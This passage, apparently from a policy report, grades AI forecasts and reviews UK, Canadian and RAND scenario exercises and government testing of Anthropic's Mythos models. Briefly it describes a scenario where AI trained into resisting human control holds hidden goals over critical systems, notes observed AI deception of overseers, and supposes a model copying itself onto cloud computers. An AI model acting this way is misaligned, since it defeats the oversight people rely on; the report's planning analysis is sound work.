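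These dates depend heavily on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Lifland and colleagues name METR's heavily redacted report as their biggest source, and METR acknowledges that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already warned, in a December 2025 note on their takeoff forecast, that there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

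Several simpler methods were also tried, and most gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because several of the methods use Anthropic's own figures, including its staff's estimates of how much AI helps them. A mistake by that one company could therefore shift most of the dates together.

### What 421 other forecasters expected of 2025

AI Digest, which explains AI to the public, asked people to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analysed the 421 responses. About half the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

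| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition problems) | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its hacking risk rating to medium | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for biological and similar weapons to high | 30% chance | Yes |
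| OpenAI raises its rating for AI acting on its own to medium | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents predicted progress on RE-Bench and FrontierMath well. Their errors elsewhere partly cancelled out, because models improved almost twice as much as expected on Cybench but only about half as much as expected on SWE-bench, measured in log-odds. On the three questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about what answering 50% every time would have scored.

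The reasons for the misses are more useful than the scores. On Cybench, some forecasters failed to extend the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores because these would attract scrutiny. On biological weapons, many argued correctly that models would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, but forecasters overlooked how soon models would give meaningful help to someone with basic training, which OpenAI's threshold also covered.

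The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. Even if it had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple each year, the top of the range many respondents used, the forecast would have been only $19 billion. Actual revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. So even people who expected AI to transform the world within 15 years underestimated how quickly revenue from it would grow.

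### Whether expecting fast progress made people better forecasters

Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. However, the AI Digest survey offers little evidence that officials should listen to whoever expects the fastest progress. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

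That comparison covers a narrow range of views, because most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Few people who expected very little from AI took part. Respondents who gave a date of 2028 forecast no better than those who gave 2035, but the survey can't show how either group would have done against real sceptics.

In the 2022 tournament, one good guess about the general pace of AI could make a forecaster look right five times, because the benchmark questions were not independent tests. *AI 2027* has the same problem, since its forecasts of coding ability, revenue and company valuations all depend on how fast AI improves.

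The *AI 2027* team also grades its own predictions, and its members helped to write the analysis of the survey. They published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so an outsider can check the arithmetic. The choice of measures is harder to check. After the prediction about public concern proved to be their biggest error, one member suggested that they should perhaps have left it out because public concern doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is a reasonable argument, but people think of such arguments more readily when a measure has gone against them. An independent grader working from a fixed list of measures would remove most of the doubt.

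The scenario's grade also depends on when it is graded. In February 2026 events were moving at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, but by November they had overtaken it on revenue and AI-driven research. The expert panel made a much larger error in the other direction, expecting slower progress on coding and time horizons than occurred. An official who made the scenario's waits half again as long, as the February grade implied, would probably have planned better for coding and time horizons than one who used the panel's medians. This supports using *AI 2027* as one input for planning the next year or two, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence, which neither the scenario's fans nor its critics have been able to test.

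### What company leaders predicted

Company leaders often know about models the public has not seen, and they have products to sell. Their record looks very different depending on how strictly someone grades it. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), published by AI Forecast Ledger, a small website without named authors, had settled five well-known predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of that year.

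Amodei's forecast looks better under Todd's rule that what leaders promise in six months takes six to 18. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, so the forecast was probably less than a year late at his own company, although it was much further off for programmers in general. An error of that size matters less to a government department that needs two years to prepare than to an investor with a deadline, because the department should have started either way.

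Altman's prediction is harder to grade because people disagree about what it means for an AI to join the workforce. *AI 2027* made a similar claim, that AI would function more like an employee in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it as fairly accurate. Leaders also rarely attach probabilities to their forecasts, so readers can't tell whether they confidently expect an outcome or only hope for it.

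Anthropic has also made a larger prediction that can soon be checked, that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define this precisely enough to grade and gave it about a 6% chance. The speed-up at Anthropic makes the prediction look less far-fetched, but it still probably won't come true on time. Even after their November revision, Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

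## The UK government's AI scenarios and planning without forecasts

Governments usually prefer a set of scenarios to a single dated story like *AI 2027*. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote one set for AI in 2023 and another in 2026. The first set is now old enough to compare with events, and the second shows what the office changed as AI improved.

### How the office built its first set

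The office worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its paper for the summit, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" because forecasts can draw on a narrow pool of expertise and leave out influences such as regulation and public acceptance. The experts also disagreed about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, with dates ranging from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it never would.

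GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains the method. Staff consulted over 70 experts from universities, companies and government for the scenarios and the risk paper together. They listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. They then narrowed down the possible futures in three steps:

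1. They described two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
2. They checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that made little sense, which left 13.
3. Experts voted on the 13 to help choose five that were diverse and interesting.

Any two outcomes from different uncertainties occur together in eight of the 32 combinations, so a single judgement that they clash removes all eight. As few as four such judgements could have cut the list to 13. The office chose the final five for variety and left out futures that were mostly favourable, because it wanted to test policies against problems. Two of the five scenarios have very advanced AI, but this doesn't mean that the experts gave it a 40% chance.

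| 2023 scenario | Capability (1 to 5) | Safety (1 to 5) | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | AI still makes mistakes, and investors have moved on to fusion and quantum computing |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | Many developers compete, some in authoritarian states, and fraud is widespread |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | Reliable specialised systems, including robots, replace workers |
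| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | Anyone can download highly capable agents, and criminals use them |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | A company sells what it calls AGI, and nobody can fully test it |

### What the public could read, and when

The government published the risk paper, with shortened versions of all five scenarios, on 25 October 2023 and promised that a fuller report would follow "shortly". The full report is dated January 2024 but was not published until 28 April 2025, 18 months after the risk paper, according to the update log for *Frontier AI* (2023), the summit paper from the science department (DSIT).

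The shortened version contained the main storylines, so the delay did limited harm. The full report added the scores, the method, estimates of how widely each sector would use AI and detailed questions for policymakers. It also listed imagined turning points in 2025 that might lead to each future. These would have helped people watch for early signs, but the public couldn't read them until a third of 2025 was over.

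One of these turning points was close to what happened. In the "Wild West" scenario, the office imagined that AI products from authoritarian states would begin to sell around the world in 2025 because they were cheap and capable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost a fraction of what Western competitors spent on training. Officials who had the January 2024 text could have read about this possibility a year ahead. Other readers first saw the 2025 date three months after DeepSeek's release. The 2023 paper had mentioned advanced models from authoritarian states, but not when they might come.

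Other turning points in the scenarios did not happen. The office imagined a conflict that cut supplies of advanced chips, and a shortage of data centres that pushed companies towards specialised systems. Instead, the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 and kept improving general-purpose models. These misses don't discredit the exercise, because the office had said it was not making predictions, but they do show that anyone waiting for those particular signs would have learned little.

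### The first set against AI in mid-2026

The 2023 capability scale ran from systems that answer one request at a time under human oversight to an early AGI that sets its own goals, improves itself and acts in the physical world. AI in mid-2026 was between the two. This is only a modest success, because almost any outcome short of superintelligence or a complete halt in progress would have fallen within that range.

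The timing was less accurate. The right-hand column below is based on the evidence the Government Office for Science collected for its 2026 revision.

| Development | In the 2023 scenarios | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that plan and carry out long tasks | A breakthrough of the late 2020s | Companies were already selling them |
| AI that deceives the people overseeing it | A worry about the most advanced system near 2030 | Researchers had observed it in experiments |
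| Severe cyberattacks that rely on AI | A growing problem in the late 2020s | Anthropic reported in 2025 that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work in a Chinese spying campaign |
| Robots controlled by AI | In wide use in one scenario | Hardware and a shortage of data still held them back |

The slowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", was already out of date. In it, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning and usually need close supervision, and investors have lost interest. By June 2026 the office itself described AI as highly autonomous and better than experts in certain fields. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. A department that had prepared equally for all five scenarios would have put a fifth of its effort into one that events ruled out within three years.

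The scenarios' biggest omission was the way progress sped up. In 2023 the experts were broadly split between those who thought more computing power and data would be enough and those who expected progress to need new model designs and algorithms. From 2024 much of the improvement came from reasoning models, which were existing designs trained in a new way. The office had noted that researchers were working on reasoning, but none of its scenarios depended on that work succeeding.

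It also treated self-improvement as something AI either could or could not do. The top of the scale included AI that improves itself, and a list of unlikely "wildcards" included an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence. The scenarios barely covered AI that does a growing share of AI research while people still direct it, which is roughly what companies had by 2026. This gap mattered because partial automation can speed up progress well before AI can do everything.

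### The 2026 rewrite

On 15 June 2026, the office published a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, with the science department and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models. They kept the method and most of the uncertainties but split job losses and the use of AI into separate ones, which made six instead of five. They rewrote all the scenarios and again scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5.

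| 2026 scenario | AI progress | Capability (1 to 5) | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows after 2028 | 1 | AI writes nearly all code, but firms limit what else it may do |
| Open Frontier | Slows after 2028 | 1 | Freely downloadable models come close to the best, and attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | The economy booms, people still oversee most work and allies share safety standards |
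| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | 5 | AI with hidden goals controls critical systems during an arms race |

The lowest capability score, 1, now means AI that is much better than the systems of 2026, and far more capable than the AI in "AI Disappoints". The scenario with the most capable AI has also become more dangerous. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" had a safety score of 4, although the experts consulted in 2023 thought that highly capable AI went most naturally with poor safety. Its successor, "Take-Off", has a safety score of 1. In that scenario, AI has picked up during training a goal of resisting human control, and people dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing the race.

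The office defined its new lowest score as AI that supports scientific discovery but cannot make breakthroughs on its own, and treated this as a possible outcome for 2030. Less than three months later, OpenAI's agents proved the Navier–Stokes result, which put AI past that level in mathematics. The lowest score may still be reasonable for open-ended work, at which models still did badly in November.

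The office gives no probabilities and says that estimating them is outside the report's scope. But it describes the middle two scenarios as a continuation of current trends, which is a kind of forecast. The report is also inconsistent about what the trend is. The METR figures in its introduction imply that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every three months, while its annex gives a doubling time of about seven months.

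The difference matters because AI in the "continuing" scenarios can complete tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from the 12 hours of February 2026. Models would reach that level in early 2027 at the three-month pace and in spring 2028 at the seven-month pace. For programming at least, a scenario in which AI reaches it only around 2030 looks more like a slowdown. The office warns that METR's measure covers only tasks with clear right answers and that the scenarios don't extrapolate from any one benchmark. Those points are a fair defence for management or care work, but officials are still left unsure what "continuation" means.

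For someone worried about a sudden gain, the scenarios' most serious weakness is their dates. In the two slow scenarios, progress slows after 2028, while Transformation Economy and Take-Off describe their most advanced systems "from 2029 onwards". None of the five has a major break in the trend in 2026 or 2027. An official writing a two-year plan would find little difference between them, although some credible forecasters were by then expecting AGI within one to four years. The office also dropped the dated turning points it had included in its first set of scenarios. It advises departments to decide for themselves what to measure to tell which scenario is approaching.

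### Who has used them

The Government Office for Science says that the scenarios are in regular demand and that departments have used them widely to test policies, but it names no policy tested with the 2023 set. Staff from 12 departments attended workshops for the new set, which shows interest but gives little evidence of whether the scenarios influenced later decisions.

In a stress test, officials ask whether a policy would still work in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change now to make it work. They can also plan backwards from a future they want, or introduce a shock, such as an agreed safety check that turns out not to work.

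The report's one detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. Its staff considered what the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios would each mean for patients, health workers, social care and Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, researchers and people from the AI industry. According to their account, they used the interviews to refine the scenarios. The account includes no example of a budget, rule or plan that changed.

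The department also left out both slow scenarios, because its staff thought the question was how the health service would use advanced AI, not whether advanced AI would exist. This was probably sensible, but the department was in effect making its own forecast, because the office had declined to say which futures were likely. Another department could make the opposite choice from the same document, which would undermine the office's hope that the scenarios will give the whole government a shared baseline.

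There seems to be no independent evaluation of how departments used either set of scenarios, and it is unknown whether the first set changed any decision. The first set did reach officials early and led to a revision, which is more than many foresight reports achieve.

### A Canadian workshop and RAND's crisis games

Canada took superintelligence more seriously, and sooner. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry.

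The organisers used three uncertainties: how fast capabilities grow, whether people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier. They described five paths for capabilities, from a stall to exponential growth. Three of their five scenarios for 2030 involve superintelligence. In one, several rivals each control such a system, in another a single actor does, and in the third nobody can control it. They chose scenarios that revealed neglected security risks, so the number involving superintelligence is again no guide to how likely it is. But Canadian officials spent a day on a possibility that the British office had listed only as a wildcard in its first set of scenarios.

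The workshop's main recommendation was that governments prepare now for AGI or superintelligence within five years. The more ambitious proposals include international limits on military AI and a ban on developing superintelligence until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. The report, published in 2026, does not describe any response by the Canadian government.

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises start later, when a crisis has begun. Girven, a member of the team, reports 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with over 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average one had about 13 players. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year while an American company claims to have built it already and asks Washington for help.

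Players in six runs of that scenario had similar difficulties. They needed a credible way to check the company's claim, an arrangement for working with AI companies, rapid analysis of the threat and the ability to act quickly. These lessons are more specific than most from scenarios, because a government can find out today whether it has a team that could check such a claim. However, the evidence comes from RAND's own account of its games, and an official with a full staff may not hesitate as a player did in a two-hour game.

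### Preparing the response instead of predicting the crisis

In capability-based planning, a government works out what it would need to be able to do in many different crises, then builds the abilities it would need most often. Here "capability" means something a government can do, such as shutting down a service, not the skill of an AI model. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments should plan for AI this way because experts disagree widely about when advanced AI will come.

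They object to ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for whichever ranks highest. Pandemic influenza was the top risk on Britain's register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms. The example only partly supports their case, because the forecast that a pandemic was a leading risk was right. The mistake was to prepare too narrowly, for one kind of pandemic.

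Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials think less likely than once in 100,000 years. An unfamiliar danger from AI can be excluded on either ground simply because nobody knows how to estimate its timing or likelihood.

Planning a response is in some ways easier than forecasting. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company switch the machines off.

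Mengesha and colleagues propose a method in three steps:

1. Planners collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they use three either-or questions, such as whether the harm is intended, and find a scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers. A complete set would have 32 scenarios.
2. They list what a government might have to do and rate each ability against each scenario. Does it apply? Could officials use it in time without special preparation? Is there a substitute? They then score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.
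3. They choose a rule for setting priorities. Under a "no-regret" rule, for example, an ability scores a point for every scenario in which it helps at least moderately and does not have the worst side effects.

The British office also began with 32 combinations but cut them to five. Keeping every combination makes it harder for planners to favour the stories they find most interesting. In the US, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of emergency capabilities were about terrorism, which skewed the list towards it.

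In a pilot, the ability to mobilise government institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every ranking rule. If that held up, ministers could start building both before they agreed about AI timelines. The order changed when the ranking counted only actions that could stop a crisis by themselves. Mobilising institutions was enough in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system was enough in 32%.

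These results are only illustrative. The team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of its 65 abilities, rating each at most twice. An ability as general as "mobilise institutions" also seems almost certain to help in most crises. A more informative finding, if a larger panel of experts confirmed it, is that existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis but were much less ready for a loss of control.

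The team also compared its crisis scenarios with the five British futures. Each crisis could happen in at least two of the futures, so a minister could not dismiss any as relevant only to Take-Off. Most still fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. The team's main criticism of the British scenarios is that they describe possible worlds without working out what the government would have to do in them. Britain's existing National Capabilities Assessment, which covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities in 2026, could fill that gap.

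### How soon, and how much?

A finance minister who accepts all this still has to decide how much to spend this year. Using the cost and loss rule to decide requires some estimate of probability. By that rule, a standing response team that costs £20 million a year and would prevent a £1 billion loss is worth having only if the chance of needing it is above 2% a year.

Planners who count every scenario equally are still weighting them. Suppose one ability helps in 20 of the 32 scenarios and another helps in eight of the others. A simple count favours the first, but if there is a 60% chance that the next crisis will be one of those eight, the second is the better investment at the same price. Mengesha and colleagues accept that planners can add such weights, though they distrust the weights.

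The disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears. Deciding which official takes charge, or drafting an emergency power, takes so little effort that it is worthwhile at almost any plausible probability of the scenario. Large spending, such as on a government computing centre for checking companies' claims, needs at least a rough forecast to justify it.

Sarma and colleagues take a middle position. They want planners to use forecasts to build scenarios, and to revise their plans when AI crosses agreed triggers. Besides the software project lasting several weeks, they suggest a trigger for when AI has largely automated more than half of AI research. They also think the timing of action should depend on the decision. For example, investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines, while help for workers can respond to job losses as they appear.

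Triggers only work if someone can tell when AI has crossed them. METR's public measure was already unreliable above 16 hours in May 2026, so it could not have confirmed that AI could do several weeks' work. The research trigger depends on figures that companies hold. Anthropic's closest published figure rose from 1% to 26% in five months, and at that pace AI could cross the 50% line between two annual reviews. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

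A trigger must also leave enough time to prepare, so setting one requires a forecast of the pace:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose officials think AI becomes dangerous in some field when it can do a month's work, about 167 hours, and they need 12 months to prepare. If the length of task AI can do doubles every seven months, they should act when it reaches about 51 hours. If it doubles every three months, they should act at about 10 hours, a level the best models had already passed by February 2026. Officials who planned for the slower pace would get only about five months' notice if the faster one occurred. Planning for the faster pace and being wrong would mean being ready early, which is usually less harmful.

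## Government testing institutes and the release of Claude Mythos

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could help officials check such triggers, because they test the strongest models, often before the public can use them. In spring 2026 they faced the kind of sudden gain they exist to detect. Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public.

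### How the institutes work

AISI is part of the UK's science department and has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its work covers cyberattack, biology, chemistry and other fields that matter for national security. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how staff have had to keep making the cyber tests harder. They started by questioning models in a chat window and then set them self-contained hacking puzzles. They now also use cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must attack in many linked steps. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

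AISI publishes many of its results and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, works more privately. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often give CAISI versions with few or no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Its staff can test in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through a taskforce. These arrangements should get results to the right officials quickly, but outsiders can't work out a hit rate or false alarm share from a count of evaluations.

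The May agreements came four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They gave CAISI early access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, which the government had renegotiated. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the May agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

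Both institutes need the companies' consent to test models before release. In September 2026, Anthropic released a later model, Mythos 5.1, without letting AISI test it first. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. The UK government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Mythos 5.1 may be an exception, but because companies choose which models to withhold, an institute that tests most models can still miss an important one.

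### Who knew about Mythos, and when

Anthropic has used the Mythos name for several models. Mythos Preview came out in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. Fable 5, also released in June, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| Late March | Anthropic accidentally leaks the model's existence |
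| Before 7 April | Anthropic briefs US officials, and AISI tests the model |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to selected organisations |
| 15 April | British ministers warn business leaders |
| 7–8 May | Anthropic briefs the chief information officers of US agencies |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations |
| 12 June | The US government orders a suspension, and Anthropic switches both models off |
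| 26 June | The government lets some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on Fable 5 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on Mythos Preview, describes signs during training, even before February, that the model would be unusually capable. The company was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely.

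The public first heard of the model about two weeks before the launch, when a badly configured website exposed a draft blog post. The post warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* also reports that, before the launch, Anthropic briefed CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American power plants, banks and other essential services. Neither the company nor the agencies have published the dates of those briefings.

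Britain's AISI describes its first tests of the model as "pre-deployment", which places them before 7 April, but gives no starting date. When the United States first tested the model is less clear. Anthropic's technical report mentions early testing by "government organizations" without naming them. On launch day, Platformer could not establish whether the US government had accepted Anthropic's offer of help with an evaluation. Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI was testing the model and the National Security Agency was using it, while CISA still had no access.

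### The restricted programme for defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Both groups could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems, with up to $100 million in free usage. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks, so at launch some large companies probably had more practical experience with it than most governments.

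The programme found flaws faster than people could deal with them. By launch day the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, it described checking, reporting and patching these flaws as the bottleneck. A few weeks' notice is therefore less useful than it sounds, because defenders need time to fix flaws after learning about them.

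### Lead time for each group

Lead time depends on which event counts as the arrival of the danger. The table uses both the announcement on 7 April and the release of Fable 5 on 9 June, when the public could first use a model of this class, though with safeguards.

| Group | First known warning or access | Notice before 7 April | Notice before 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 February at the latest | At least 42 days | At least 105 days |
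| AISI | Before 7 April | Probably less than 42 days | Over 63 days |
| CAISI and CISA | Before 7 April | Not known | Over 63 days |
| People who read about the leak | Late March | About 14 days | About 77 days |
| Governments with no early access | 7 April, unless they noticed the leak | None | 63 days |
| British business leaders, from ministers | 15 April | None | 55 days |
| US agencies' chief information officers, from Anthropic | 7 May | None | 33 days |

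England's horizon scanners aim to give the NHS about 20 months' notice of a new drug. AISI probably had less than six weeks' notice of Mythos Preview. That is still more than the 11 days' notice a government with full access to OpenAI could have had before the Navier–Stokes announcement, but too short for most new spending or legislation.

Most of the notice before 9 June came from Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. If the company had released it to everyone on 7 April, the two right-hand columns would be the same. A general release may never have been likely, since Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous abilities, told Axios that there had been no formal plan to release this version generally (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). But a competitor with the same model could have chosen differently, and neither institute had the power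 to stop it.

A more important deadline for defenders is the date when attackers get a similar model without safeguards. Graham, the developer's own expert, had full knowledge of the model and expected other companies to catch up in six to 18 months. On at least one of AISI's tests, OpenAI caught up sooner. Its GPT-5.5, which was public by 12 June, finished the 32-step range in three of ten attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

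Freely downloadable models are a greater worry because nobody can withdraw them. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that these models would catch up at finding flaws in about six months. AISI later found that leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With the same delay, a downloadable model would match Mythos Preview between August and early November 2026. The announcement therefore gave defenders perhaps four to seven months to fix their systems, much longer than the notice the institutes had of the model.

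### How the warning travelled

British authorities warned companies quickly. Eight days after the announcement, two ministers wrote to business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Just over two weeks after the announcement, the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to companies that run essential services and cited AISI's evaluation. There is no public evidence yet on how many of those companies changed anything.

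AISI's findings lost some precision as others reported them. AISI found "continued improvement" on hacking puzzles and "significant improvement" on its simulated networks. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* describes the models as substantially more capable of cyberattack than any AISI had tested before, while Ofcom called Mythos Preview "incrementally more capable". Security managers who each read only one of these accounts could have reached quite different conclusions about how urgent the problem was.

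American agencies learned about Claude Mythos at different times. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May, a month after the launch, and a House committee in mid-May. According to Defense One (2026), CISA had known about the model since before the launch but couldn't use it until mid-June. An agency without access can repeat general warnings but can't use the model to look for flaws in the systems it protects.

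Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. There is no proof that the fight delayed anyone's access, but it shows a weakness of relying on voluntary cooperation. A company and a government may be on bad terms when one has something urgent to tell the other.

### What the trends implied before April

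Readers of AISI's public report in December 2025 had fair warning that AI models were getting better at cyber tasks. Models completed about half of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. According to the UK government's summary, the length of cyber tasks AI could do alone was doubling roughly every eight months.

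AISI measures this with its own version of the time horizon, usually at an 80% success rate. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it privately re-estimated the doubling time in February 2026 at 4.7 months since late 2024. This was much closer to the truth, but the government does not seem to have publicised the faster pace until mid-April. British officials may therefore have known for about two months that the published trend was too slow. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview for most of that time.

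AISI stresses that its trend lines are not predictions, but extending them shows what a planner would have expected. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tests. The first two rows below project that figure forward by a little over six months.

| Basis | 80% cyber horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trend published in late 2025 (doubling every 8 months) | About 27 minutes |
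| AISI's private estimate of February 2026 (every 4.7 months) | About 40 minutes |
| Mythos Preview, as tested | Too long to measure, possibly 8 hours or more |

Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. An 80% horizon of eight hours would be 12 times as long as the faster trend implied, and would put the model about 17 months ahead of that trend and 33 months ahead of the published one.

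Those figures are rough. By a standard formula, solving six tasks out of six is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54% on tasks of that length, and AISI had few measurements of how long such tasks take people. The extrapolation also starts from a single model, Sonnet 4.5, which may lie off the trend line. But the conclusion would hold even if the errors were fairly large, because a two-hour horizon would still have been three times what the faster trend implied.

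Other tests suggest a smaller jump. On the 32-step range, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but drew no conclusion about whether it could defeat well-defended ones.

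The record of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, was another clue for outsiders. It had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but in several hundred attempts it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice. Anyone who had seen AI hacking scores beat most forecasts at the end of 2025 might have guessed that this success rate would rise, though an optimist about security could have found it reassuring. As with the mathematics results, the low success rate was an early sign of an ability that soon became reliable.

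Few outsiders could have predicted the size of the gain, however. Anthropic tracks its models with a private version of Epoch's index, and the trend became 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, depending on where the company placed the break. It traced the change to specific advances by its human researchers but kept the details secret. According to Platformer, Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The skill came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, so anyone scanning only cybersecurity research would have found little sign of it in advance.

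### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to DW. Fable 5 passed questions about hacking or biology to an older model. In the several weeks before the release, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. They found no method that unlocked all of its hacking skills.

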